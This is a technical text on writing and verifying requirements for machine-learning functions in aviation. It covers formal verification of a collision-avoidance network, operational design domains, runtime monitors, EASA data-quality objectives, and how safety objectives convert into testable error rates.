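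In 2023 Cofer, Liu and Osipychev used a tool called Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network had eight inputs, including the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and one output, a turn of up to 3 degrees per second to either side. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and receives rewards or penalties, so there was no table of right answers to compare it with. Boeing's engineers had already tried it in a controlled flight test with two aeroplanes.

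The main property concerned the minimum separation of 2,000 metres. When the aircraft are exactly that far apart, the network shall not choose a turn that brings them closer if it could have avoided doing so. The distance d changes at the rate

ḋ = vᵢ cos α − vₒ cos φ

Here vₒ and vᵢ are the speeds of the network's aircraft and the other aircraft. The angles φ and α are measured from the line joining the two aircraft to their respective headings, with φ measured after the turn. If the speeds are equal and the other aircraft is on the right, the distance shrinks when the network's aircraft ends up pointing further to the right than the other. For example, if the other aircraft's heading is 2 degrees to the right of the network's aircraft's heading, a right turn of 1 degree in the next second is acceptable, but a turn of 2.5 degrees is not. The network's output matters only when the headings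 differ by less than 3 degrees, because it cannot turn the aircraft further than that in a second.

Marabou found violations for every tested direction to the other aircraft. The researchers also described six typical encounters and the response they expected in each. All inputs led to the expected response in only one encounter, where the two aircraft flew close together in the same direction. In the other five, including a head-on approach, Marabou found inputs that led to the wrong response. The researchers think the training simulation rarely reached these situations. They suggest adding the inputs Marabou found to the training data, since the right response to them is usually clear.

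A counterexample shows that a bad response is possible, but not how often it will occur in flight. A network can also satisfy every stated property and still be useless. For example, a network that always output 0 would meet a requirement that its output never exceed 1.1. The ACAS Xu properties took expert knowledge to write, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* warns that even an expert may not cover every corner case. It takes the view, shared by others in the field, that specification is harder than verification.

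Some newer work on formal properties addresses how engineers write them. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which Agogino and colleagues describe, translates a restricted form of English into logic that other tools can check. The requirement about reference values then has four parts: the condition (both inputs match the reference point), the component (the network), the time limit (one second) and the response (an output no more than 0.01 from the reference value). FRET can also check whether a set of requirements is realisable, meaning that for every possible input, some output meets all of them. For instance, if the reference value were 1.2 at some point, no output could be within 0.01 of it and also stay below 1.1.

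A precisely worded requirement can still be wrong. One of the NASA samples is meant to make it very unlikely that the aircraft turns by more than 35 degrees. The inequality in the formal version is reversed, so the requirement instead makes it very unlikely that the aircraft ever points within 35 degrees of its course. FRET's simulator shows how a requirement plays out over time, which can help engineers catch such errors.

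Other researchers are looking for properties that apply to more than one function. ForMuLA covered stability, robustness and monotonicity. For the remaining-life network, a monotonicity property could be that more wear shall never increase the estimate. Engineers can require this even though they cannot measure the true remaining life. They can also build stated properties into training, which is the subject of *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025).

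### From a vague requirement to a testable one

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give example requirements for a self-driving car's stop-sign detector. Because the car needs room to brake and its camera takes many images of each sign as it approaches, they require the detector to find any stop sign on the planned path in 95 per cent of the images taken within 80 metres of it. They also limit false detections to less than 1 per cent per image and errors in a sign's position to 1.2 metres.

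For the network, Paterson and colleagues replace these three limits with a single figure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false alarms and misplaced boxes, so a good result on one can offset a poor result on another. They acknowledge that the developer then has to show that a network scoring 0.90 meets all three limits.

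A requirement for the traffic camera could start as "The camera shall reliably detect nearby aircraft." "Detect" might mean a box in an image, a warning light or a position, so the engineers specify the output and a time limit (again a made-up figure): "The ML constituent shall report a bearing for each nearby aircraft within 0.2 seconds of each image."

Engineers need a reference to check the function's bearing against. In a flight test, both aircraft can carry satellite receivers, and engineers can calculate the true bearing from the recorded positions and the heading of the aircraft with the camera. Human labels would be a poor choice, because annotators may overlook a distant aircraft.

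"Reliably" is replaced by a requirement that the bearing be correct to within 1 degree in at least 95 per cent of images. These numbers are invented, and a real project would have to derive them from its safety objectives. Testing to this tolerance requires accurate reference positions. If a recorded position is wrong by 10 metres sideways, the calculated bearing of an aircraft 500 metres away is wrong by more than 1 degree. The testers need positions accurate to about 1 metre, which reduces the error to about 0.1 degrees. They must also choose one point on the other aircraft to define its bearing, because a 10-metre wingspan covers more than a degree at 500 metres.

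"Nearby" becomes a set of conditions: the size of the other aircraft, its distance, and the weather and light listed in the ODD. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends attaching a defined set of conditions to each performance requirement in this way, so that testers can measure performance separately in different parts of the operating conditions. With a verification method added, the requirement reads:

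> When an aeroplane with a wingspan of at least 10 metres is in the camera's field of view and between 500 metres and 2 kilometres away, under any conditions in the ODD, the ML constituent shall report the bearing of the aeroplane's centre within 0.2 seconds of each image. In at least 95 per cent of images, the reported bearing shall be within 1 degree of the bearing calculated from the recorded positions of both aircraft and the heading of the aircraft carrying the camera. Verification shall use flight-test recordings that the developers have not used for training or tuning, and shall give a separate result for each set of conditions.

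A constituent that reported an aircraft at every possible bearing would meet this requirement, so the engineers also need to set a limit on false reports.

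## Stating the conditions under which it must work

The requirement for the traffic camera applies "under any conditions in the ODD", so engineers have to write those conditions down. Conventional equipment has stated limits too, such as a temperature range, but for a learned function the conditions also determine which data engineers collect and what the aircraft must check in flight. EASA's *Concept Paper*, a preview of the agency's future requirements for machine learning, therefore calls for a more formal description than aviation engineers usually write.

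### From a concept of operations to an ODD

The work starts with a concept of operations, which describes from the users' point of view who uses the system, what they use it for, and which tasks the person and the machine each perform. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding step-by-step scenarios. Some of these should take the system outside its designed conditions to make its limits and fallbacks clear.

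From this description, engineers derive an operational domain (OD), which lists the conditions for the whole system. They then refine the OD into an operational design domain (ODD) for each ML constituent. The names can be confusing because car makers use "ODD" for the whole vehicle and some aviation authors use it at both levels.

The OD and ODD need not have the same limits. EASA allows the ODD to be narrower, for example if the system must operate in worse weather than the model can handle well enough. Another part of the system then has to cover the remaining conditions. Occasionally the ODD may be wider than the OD, because training on a wider range of conditions can improve the model.

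### From flight conditions to image properties

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works through these steps for a camera system that helps an aircraft land. One stage draws a box around the runway in each image, a second finds the runway's four corners, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from those corners.

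The OD starts with a cone of permitted approaches. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) from the aiming point, which is 300 metres beyond the start of the runway. Its path to that point must slope at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and lie within 4 degrees of the centre line. Three more ranges limit pitch, roll and yaw.

The network receives only pixels, so engineers have to express these conditions as properties of the image.

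| Condition in the OD | Property of the image | Basis for the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, height and runway dimensions | Apparent size and shape of the runway | Geometry and the camera's focal length |
| Sideways position, pitch, roll and yaw | Position and tilt of the runway in the image | The same geometry |
| Visibility and other weather | Contrast and brightness | A physical model or measurements |
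| Runway type | Visible markings and edges | Expert judgement |

The simplest conversion is for apparent width, which equals the focal length in pixels times the runway's width, divided by its distance. If the focal length is 3,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide covers 135 pixels from 1 kilometre away and 27 pixels from 5 kilometres.

Engineers could use a common definition of visibility, the distance at which haze reduces contrast to 5 per cent. In uniform haze with visibility V, the share of contrast left at distance d is 0.05 raised to the power d/V. If V is 5 kilometres, 55 per cent is left at 1 kilometre and 5 per cent at 5 kilometres. The faintest runways are therefore also the smallest in the image, and the data must include runways that are both faint and small.

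Runway type is harder to convert. Cappi and colleagues ask experts which features a person relies on to recognise a runway. A runway must have a four-sided outline, clear edges and its main markings. A control tower or tyre marks may help, but the network must also work without them. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. Cars or a central barrier indicate a motorway. The lists of features vary with distance, because the markings are invisible from far away. Engineers can later use the lists to check a trained network. If an analysis shows that the network recognises runways by the colour of the grass, they need to change the training data or retrain the network.

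The refinement can also change the OD. An object detector cannot easily tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so Cappi and colleagues required the aircraft to be in the approach cone of only one runway. The runway also had to be fully visible and have certain markings. Their first generator of training images, Google Earth Studio, could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted the function to clear daylight until they added a second generator. Like other derived requirements, such restrictions must go back to the people responsible for the system and its safety.

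The conditions must also agree with each other. Cappi and colleagues measure distance from the aiming point, so at the minimum distance of 150 metres the aircraft has already passed the start of the runway. Part of the runway is then behind the camera, which contradicts the condition that the whole runway be visible.

### What an ODD entry contains

Werner and colleagues write the ODD as a table, with a column stating whether each condition is included or excluded. Engineers assume that anything missing from the table has no effect on the function, and they must validate that assumption. An entry for the landing camera, with invented values and an added line for dependence, could read:

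- Parameter: apparent width of the runway, in pixels (included)
- Range: 25 to 400
- Distribution: half of all images below 47, as on an approach at constant speed
- Dependence: for a 45-metre runway, 135,000 divided by the distance in metres
- Source: camera

The distribution matters because engineers estimate generalisation on the assumption that images in flight follow the same distribution as the data. If they spread the data evenly between 25 and 400 pixels, only 6 per cent of the images would be below 47 pixels, although the aircraft would spend half of the approach in that range. Separate requirements on representativeness cover whether a dataset matches the stated distribution.

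Knowing a parameter's source helps engineers work out which sensor errors could affect it and whether the aircraft can check it in flight. Some parameters, such as the weather visible in an image, have no sensor of their own but still belong in the operational design domain (ODD) because the training data must cover them.

### Ranges and correlated parameters

Giving each parameter its own range is misleading when the parameters vary together. The engineers specified the approach cone by distance and angle. If they had used distance and height instead, the ranges would have been about 150 to 5,560 metres for distance and about 6 to 370 metres for height. On a graph, those two ranges form a rectangle, but the permitted approaches fill only a narrow wedge covering about 22 per cent of the rectangle.

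If a tester picked values at random from the two ranges, nearly four-fifths of the tests would be of approaches that the cone rules out. A monitor that checked each range separately would accept an aircraft 300 metres high and 500 metres from the aiming point, which would have to descend at 31 degrees. Cappi and colleagues avoid both problems by specifying the angle. When no such substitute exists, the ODD has to state how one range depends on another. EASA allows for such dependent ranges and wants experts to review them.

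### The ODDs for PYCASX

Werner and colleagues tried their format on PYCASX, an experimental collision-avoidance system inspired by ACAS X. It uses neural networks to compress the advice tables, with one constituent for vertical and another for horizontal advice. The OD covers aeroplanes flying between 10,000 and 66,000 feet in one class of European airspace, without adverse weather. Each aircraft must broadcast its position by radio, with a range of at least 20 nautical miles.

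The vertical constituent does not need the aircraft's latitude or absolute altitude, only the difference in height between the two aircraft. Its ODD limits this difference to 10,000 feet up or down. The limit follows from two other entries, because aircraft closing vertically at 5,000 feet per minute each would cover 10,000 feet in the maximum warning time of 60 seconds. The horizontal constituent's maximum distance follows in the same way, because two aircraft approaching head-on at 600 knots each cover 20 nautical miles in 60 seconds. The minimum radio range in the OD is also 20 nautical miles. If the designers lengthened the warning time, they would have to change both the height and distance limits.

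Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the format cannot express this kind of dependence for each moment of an encounter. With 10 seconds left, the vertical gap can close by only about 1,670 feet, but the table still allows a gap of 10,000 feet. In half of the combinations of time and vertical gap that the table allows, the aircraft cannot reach the same height in time, so the right advice is usually to do nothing. A network that was right in all of those cases and in 90 per cent of the others would score 95 per cent on tests spread evenly across all the combinations.

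Some entries are also unrealistic. Both ODDs set the pilot's reaction time and the satellite navigation error to zero. Applied strictly, they would exclude every real encounter. Werner and colleagues filled in the distribution column only for constants, because the other distributions depend on data they had not yet collected.

Even so, the tables are more informative than an earlier ODD that MLEAP, a European research project, produced for the same task. That ODD had six parameters and did not mention the type of aircraft. Developers could therefore have trained on encounters with helicopters, and a monitor based on the ODD would not have checked for them.

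### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts may not know how all the parameters depend on each other, especially when weather is involved. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) propose deriving the ODD from recorded operating conditions. Their method needs records that belong in the ODD and can also use records known to lie outside it. Engineers must document the resolution of the recordings, the share of valid conditions the ODD may wrongly exclude, and how strictly it must reject the records known to lie outside it.

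The program sets some valid records aside and merges duplicates among the rest. It then places a bell-shaped function on each remaining record, with a value of 1 at the record and close to 0 far away. Records with close neighbours get wide bells and isolated records get narrow ones. For any new condition x, the program combines the values α₁, α₂ and so on into a single score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

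Two records that each contribute 0.6 give a score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If a record known to be outside the ODD scores too high, the program narrows the bells responsible. Finally, it uses the records it set aside to choose a threshold, and any condition that scores at or above the threshold is inside the ODD.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on collision-avoidance data, using 622,110 vertical records and 385,925 horizontal ones. They knew the correct ODDs, so they could check the result on a million points for each. More than 99 per cent of the points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But with the threshold set to exclude 10 per cent of valid records, it accepted only 59 per cent of the vertical points that were inside, and 46 per cent of the horizontal ones. The recordings did not cover large parts of the known ODD. Some of the missing combinations of values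 may never occur in flight, but the method cannot distinguish those from rare ones.

The method did much better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. With a region removed from the vertical data, the hull still wrongly accepted 55 per cent of test points there. The new method accepted 4 per cent, and about half a per cent when given records from the region as counterexamples.

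Christensen and colleagues point out that dense data does not show that a condition is safe. An ODD derived from recordings will include any dangerous conditions they contain and omit safe ones that nobody recorded. If engineers derive the ODD from the training data, that data will also appear to cover the ODD however much is missing. Werner and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, recommend exploring datasets for parameters that experts missed, but not generating the ODD from data alone. They also find it unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD based on collected data. The method is most useful for checking an ODD that experts have written, since it can reveal combinations that their ranges allow but the recordings never contain.

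### Detecting that the aircraft has left the ODD

A system also has to recognise when its stated conditions no longer hold. EASA asks for requirements on monitoring the ODD and on detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A made-up example for the landing camera is:

> When the lateral path angle has been more than 4 degrees for 0.5 seconds, the system shall mark the runway position as invalid and alert the crew within a further 0.5 seconds.

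The monitor should get the angle from satellite navigation or another independent source, because a camera function that has misplaced the runway will also miscalculate the angle. The source must also be accurate enough. An error of 5 metres changes the angle by almost 2 degrees at 150 metres, though it matters little at 5 kilometres. Engineers also need to limit false alarms, since a system that often rejects good results is of little use to the crew.

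Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured this cost. They distinguish three kinds of monitor and built a simple version of each for runway detection:

- An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions. Theirs compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the six ranges of the approach cone.
- An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data. Theirs measured each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and rejected extreme values.
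- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model is making a mistake. Theirs rejected a detection if values inside the network fell outside the ranges seen in correct detections.

The first two can run before the network, as the input filter does in an FAA example of a runway-alignment function. The researchers used LARD, the public set of runway images that Cappi and colleagues also used. They kept only the 64 per cent of its 12,212 training images that were inside the cone. They then tested the detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, counting a detection as correct only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped closely. The figures below are percentages of all test images.

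| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other, but also conclude that the loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use. The figures also suggest that the monitors did only slightly better than random rejection. They rejected 41 per cent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. The detector was wrong on about 18 per cent of the images that passed all three monitors, compared with 20 per cent without monitoring. The ODD monitor has a separate justification, because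 it keeps the function within the conditions for which the applicant has evidence, whether or not the network would have been right.

Dario and colleagues then altered the images with fog, noise, blur and changes in brightness. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. In the thickest fog, the detector was wrong on 29 per cent of images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught almost all of those errors, but it rejected 95 per cent of the images to do so. The ODD excludes fog, so rejecting them was correct, and it enforced a condition that the ODD monitor had no data to check. The out-of-distribution monitor was less reliable on moderate frosted-glass blur, where the detector was wrong on 39 per cent of images and the monitor caught errors on only 6 per cent. The out-of-model-scope monitor did worst in the heaviest noise, where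 the detector was wrong on 82 per cent of images and the monitor caught errors on only 5 per cent.

### When nobody can list all the conditions

Dario and colleagues object to ODDs themselves, arguing that engineers often choose machine learning precisely because they cannot fully specify the domain. A list of parameters may then give false confidence that the description is complete.

Dario and colleagues note that engineers can still specify the conditions as limits on position, speed and weather, even if they cannot set limits for pixels. Cappi and colleagues add that engineers usually make the problem manageable by restricting the system to some of the situations a person could handle. They cite a car standard, ISO 34503, which distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from everything a vehicle may meet on the road. The designer cannot specify everything the vehicle may meet,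 but must ensure that the system operates only within the ODD.

This answer works for conditions that the aircraft can measure, but not for something that nobody thought to list, such as a runway partly resurfaced in a different colour. An approach to that runway could meet every limit of the cone in clear daylight, with all the markings visible. Dario and colleagues rely on the other two kinds of monitor for such cases, but theirs missed many errors. Checking brightness and edges may not reveal a change in what the image shows, and the researchers say detecting one requires more complex methods that interpret the content.

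An applicant could instead narrow the OD further, for example to named runways that the operator has photographed in every season and inspects for changes. The function would be useful at fewer airports, but engineers would have far fewer unknown conditions to account for.

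## Requirements on training and test data

Engineers also write requirements for the data, because a gap or error in it can do as much harm as a missing or incorrect line of code. Restricting a landing function to named runways, for example, helps only if the engineers have good pictures of those runways. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated" from the data and learning process behind it.

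The functional requirement determines how accurate the data must be. The traffic camera has to report bearings to within 1 degree, so its developers need positions accurate to about a metre. A function that only warned of traffic somewhere ahead could use much less accurate data. The ODD determines what the data must contain, such as aircraft at every distance from 500 metres to 2 kilometres, in every kind of permitted weather. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) quotes the ISO 5259 standard, which also defines data quality relative to an organisation's requirements for a specific context, so a recording may be good enough for one function but not for another.

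### Nine areas of confidence

Banks and Ashmore made an early attempt to list what data requirements should cover. They started from the qualities that low-level requirements must have under DO-178C and looked for properties of training data that would serve the same purpose.

| The training data should | Matching quality of low-level requirements |
|---|---|
| Relate to the intent of the high-level requirements | Traceable; algorithmically correct |
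| Contain no bias | Algorithmically correct |
| Be sufficient | Compliant with high-level requirements |
| Be correct in form and meaning | Accurate and consistent; algorithmically correct |
| Address normal and abnormal conditions | Compliant with high-level requirements |
| Be self-consistent | Accurate and consistent |
| Conform to standards | Conforming to standards |
| Be compatible with the target computer | Compatible with the target computer |
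| Be verifiable | Verifiable |

The last three carry over from conventional software almost unchanged, but the others require judgement. For the drone's landing detector, Banks and Ashmore think the data should include a height reading of 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing, because one sensor could plausibly fail. They consider three simultaneous failures unreasonable. Whether there is enough data depends on its variety as well as its quantity. If the team can record landings only in certain weather, the operator may have to restrict the drone's use until more data is available.

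Banks and Ashmore call the nine areas a bare minimum. Engineers still have to turn each area into measurable requirements, because nobody can test a requirement that data "be sufficient".

### Testable requirements for six properties

EASA lists similar properties in its Concept Paper and expects applicants to write data quality requirements for them. The sample requirements here are for the traffic camera, and their figures are invented.

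Completeness means that the data covers the whole operational design domain. EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into bands and counting the data points in every combination of bands.

> The test data shall include at least 100 encounters for each combination of distance, direction, light, visibility and background that the ODD allows.

Representativeness means that conditions occur in the data in the same proportions as in operation. EASA advises applicants to set requirements for the method of checking representativeness before they choose one, so that they do not pick a method because their data happens to pass.

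> In the data used to estimate average performance, the share of encounters in each visibility band shall be within 2 percentage points of that band's share in the operator's flight records for the past five years.

The accuracy requirement applies to every measurement used to produce the reference answer, including the time. An aircraft crossing at 100 metres per second, 500 metres away, changes bearing by more than 11 degrees each second. A clock error of 50 milliseconds would therefore shift its bearing by more than half a degree.

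> For each image, the recorded relative position of the two aircraft shall be accurate to 1 metre, the heading to 0.1 degrees and the time to 10 milliseconds.

Within these limits, the three errors add up to at most about a third of a degree. EASA also warns that the data may be biased if developers collect images with a different camera from the one used in flight.

Labels can be wrong even when the measurements are right. Software could draw the boxes in training images from the recorded positions, but it would treat a passing glider without a recorder as empty sky, and the network would learn to ignore gliders. People therefore need to check the images too. Errors in test labels also distort the results, so a perfect function scores 98 per cent if 2 per cent of the labels are wrong.

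> An expert shall re-examine 600 randomly chosen test labels and find no errors.

If more than 0.5 per cent of all the labels were wrong, the chance of passing this check would be less than 5 per cent.

Traceability lets engineers follow a dataset back to its source, through every intermediate version. EASA wants each operation on the data to be reproducible.

> For every image, the records shall identify the flight, the camera, the original file and each processing step. Repeating the steps on the original file shall produce an identical image.

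Such records help reveal accidental or deliberate corruption, but data of known origin can still be unsuitable. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies EASA's properties to British air traffic data. It treats the assurance of the source systems as grounds for limited confidence in the data's integrity, but not as evidence that the data is complete or useful.

A test measures how well a model handles new data only if the test set is independent of the data used to develop the model. For safety-related functions, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in the training or validation set, though it may accept some overlap when criticality is low. This rule is too weak for video, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are separate data points but almost identical.

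> No flight shall supply images to both the test set and either of the other two sets.

### EASA's data-management objectives

The Concept Paper's second issue, from March 2024, spreads this work over a series of objectives.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | Write the data quality requirements |
| DM-01 | Identify sources and collect data in accordance with the ODD |
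| DM-02 | Ensure that the labels meet the requirements |
| DM-03 | Define the operations that prepare the data |
| DM-04 | Define and document cleaning and formatting |
| DM-05 | Document any conversion into more useful inputs, such as positions and times into speed |
| DM-06 | Divide the data into training, validation and test sets |
| DM-07 | Verify the data against its requirements throughout the process |

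Some of these steps can undo others. Under DM-04, engineers may fill a missing value with an average or remove outliers, but an outlier might be the only record of a rare condition in the ODD. EASA therefore asks for a mechanism to keep the data compliant after every transformation.

In November 2025, EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The following June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. Neither proposal is yet a binding replacement for the objectives of Issue 2.

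### What MLEAP tested

EASA does not prescribe a way to measure completeness or representativeness. It commissioned the two-year MLEAP project from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis partly to find suitable methods. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report, covers three use cases:

- transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, spoken in several accents, with a target of no more than 10 per cent of words wrong
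- finding dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95 per cent
- reproducing the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables with a network

The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. They tested methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones they knew well, and finally on the use cases. One method was principal component analysis, which reduces data with many parameters to a two- or three-dimensional plot, where an empty area may indicate missing data. Another used entropy to look for parts of a dataset so varied that they probably need more samples.

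The methods gave useful information about tables of numbers and images, but not about speech embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode recordings. The researchers dismissed few methods outright, but none measured completeness or representativeness directly, and none was enough by itself. Experts had to interpret the results, for example to decide whether an empty area in a plot was a real gap. The MLEAP Consortium recommends that applicants use the ODD to plan the data and then use the trained model's behaviour to find remaining problems, but it sets no threshold for acceptable data.

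### Measuring representativeness

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) provides a possible acceptance criterion. Engineers first set a target distribution for each parameter in the ODD, based on real records if possible, and otherwise on simulation, physical reasoning or expert knowledge, in that order of preference. They then compare the data with the target.

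The ForMuLA project used the chi-squared test for this comparison. The test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts in each band, divides the square by the expected count, and adds the results across bands. Stefani and colleagues found the test unsuitable for large datasets. Suppose flights split evenly between two visibility bands but the data splits 51 to 49. With 1,000 samples, the total is 0.4, well below the usual limit of 3.84. With 100,000 samples, the total is 40 and the data fails, although the proportions are the same.

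Stefani and colleagues instead use measures of the size of the mismatch, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the target share of band x and Q(x) is its share of the data. A perfect match gives D = 0. They suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, but stress that these are guide values, not regulatory limits. For half of the approach, the runway is less than 47 pixels wide in the landing camera's image. If only 6 per cent of the images in the data were in that range, D would be about 0.75, a clear failure.

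The measure can rate a dataset as good even when a rare condition is missing entirely. To avoid dividing by zero, Stefani and colleagues give an empty band a share of one in a million. If a condition makes up 1 per cent of flights and the data contains no examples of it, D is only about 0.08, which counts as good on their scale. They also check one parameter at a time, so a dataset could have the right shares of faint runways and small runways but none that are both faint and small. They leave such combinations to a separate completeness check.

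### Filling 1,024 combinations

The completeness requirement for the traffic camera lists five conditions. If engineers divide each condition into four bands, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and collecting 100 samples of each requires 102,400 samples. At ten images a second, the camera would record that many images in less than three hours, but images from the same encounter are too alike to count as separate samples. If each encounter counts as one sample and two aircraft can fly ten encounters an hour, collecting the data takes 10,240 hours. At an assumed $2,000 an hour for both aircraft, the flights would cost more than $20 million, and adding a sixth condition with four bands would quadruple that cost.

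This estimate assumes that crews can find every combination at any time. If the rarest band of each condition occurs 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the rarest combination occurs once in 100,000 encounters. Recording 100 examples of it in ordinary traffic would take about ten million encounters. Test crews can choose the distance, direction and background, but they have to wait for the right light and visibility. The rarest pairing of light and visibility occurs about 88 hours a year. The 64 combinations that include this pairing need 640 flight hours, so one pair of aircraft would take more than seven years to record them, even flying in every suitable hour.

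Engineers can shorten the plan by removing combinations that do not matter, as Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) did for vertical collision avoidance in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They removed cases such as a large height difference seconds before the closest approach, which cut the number of combinations by about 60 per cent. A program then compared the rest with 1.97 million rows of recorded data and listed the gaps. The same reduction for the traffic camera would leave about 410 combinations and 41,000 encounters. Stefani and colleagues would drop merely improbable combinations only if the authority agrees.

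Covering every pair of bands requires far fewer encounters than covering every combination. Sixteen well-chosen combinations contain all 160 pairs, which reduces the plan to 1,600 encounters. EASA anticipates pairwise coverage in another objective, according to Stefani and colleagues. However, a pairwise plan could miss a failure that occurs only with low sun, haze and a bright background together. The applicant could also exclude the rarest light and visibility conditions from the ODD, but the aircraft would then have to recognise them in flight.

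Including equal numbers of every combination also makes the set unrepresentative. A representative set of 102,400 encounters would contain about one example of the rarest combination, so a set with 100 examples exaggerates its frequency a hundredfold. Engineers can correct for this by measuring the error rate in each combination and weighting it by how often the combination occurs. However, 100 encounters give only a rough estimate of each error rate. If the function is wrong in 5 of them, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent.

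### Synthetic data

When engineers cannot record enough samples of rare conditions, they can generate new ones by simulation or augment real ones, for example by rotating, flipping or cropping images. The FAA's runway-alignment example includes a requirement for augmentation. EASA accepts both methods for filling gaps. For testing, it prefers real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at the limits of the flight envelope. When a network imitates an accurate existing model, however, EASA allows that model to supply all the data.

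Augmentation can introduce errors. A flipped picture of a runway shows the runway number backwards, and a flipped traffic image needs a new label because the other aircraft has changed sides. Altered copies must stay in the same set as the original, whether training or test, or the test set is no longer independent. An encounter with 99 altered copies still counts as one encounter, because all the images show the same aircraft on the same day.

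Banks and Ashmore expect synthetic data to be invaluable for situations too dangerous to stage, such as landings with failed sensors. They also warn that generating data from a limited set of recordings can amplify any bias in them. If none of the recorded landings was on soft ground, thousands of generated landings may include none either.

Engineers could require evidence that synthetic images are a fair substitute:

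> For each combination of conditions that has both real and synthetic images, the function's error rates on the two kinds of image shall differ by at most 1 percentage point.

Engineers can make this comparison only for conditions where they have real images, but they most want synthetic images for conditions where they have none. They then have to assume, for example, that a simulator that works in light haze also works in thick haze. This assumption is easier to defend if the simulator calculates how haze scatters light than if it only makes pictures look hazy. The function can also make different errors on real and synthetic images even when the error rates are equal, so engineers should compare which images it gets wrong.

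### Data requirements and behaviour

If training data takes the place of low-level requirements, good data nearly guarantees good behaviour for a network that reproduces a complete table. A camera's data, however, gives the correct outputs only for the recorded images. Two networks with different starting weights can learn those images perfectly and still produce different outputs for a new one.

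Stefani and colleagues treat covering a combination of conditions as a prerequisite for correct behaviour under those conditions, not proof of it, because a test can exercise a faulty part of the input space without the fault affecting the output. The traffic camera therefore still needs its requirement for bearings accurate to within 1 degree, however good its data is.

Gaps in the test data are more dangerous than gaps in the training data. When a network has been trained without images of haze, tests in haze can reveal the resulting errors before the aircraft enters service. If the test images also lack haze, the function can pass every test and then fail the first time the aircraft flies in haze. A team that can make only a few flights in rare weather therefore has good reason to reserve some of them for testing, even if the network would learn more from training on data from all of them.

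## Turning safety objectives into performance requirements

The traffic camera's requirement allows a wrong bearing in 5 per cent of images. In a real project, that figure would have to follow from the safety assessment. But a safety assessment produces probabilities per flight hour, whereas a model test produces errors per image. Engineers have never had to convert between the two for conventional software, because DO-178C deliberately assigns it no failure probability.

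In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) expects regulators to ask for both a DAL for the ML constituent and a share of the quantitative safety objective. Pai found no aviation guidance on how to convert that share into a figure that developers can test.

### From flight hours to images

Suppose the failure of a camera function would be major, with an objective of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and the function produces 10 outputs a second, or 36,000 an hour. If every wrong output causes the failure, the tolerable error rate per output is

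10⁻⁵ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Testers have no practical way to demonstrate such a low rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, testers need about 3/p outputs without an error, which brings this chance down to 5 per cent (the "rule of three"). Here that means 1.1 × 10¹⁰ outputs, or 300,000 flight hours, which would take one aircraft 34 years of flying day and night.

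However, few systems act on a single output. Suppose later software compares successive outputs, so that only ten wrong outputs in a row are hazardous. If errors are independent, the probability of ten in a row is p¹⁰, and an error rate of about 11 per cent meets the objective. By the rule of three, 27 error-free outputs would be enough to demonstrate that rate.

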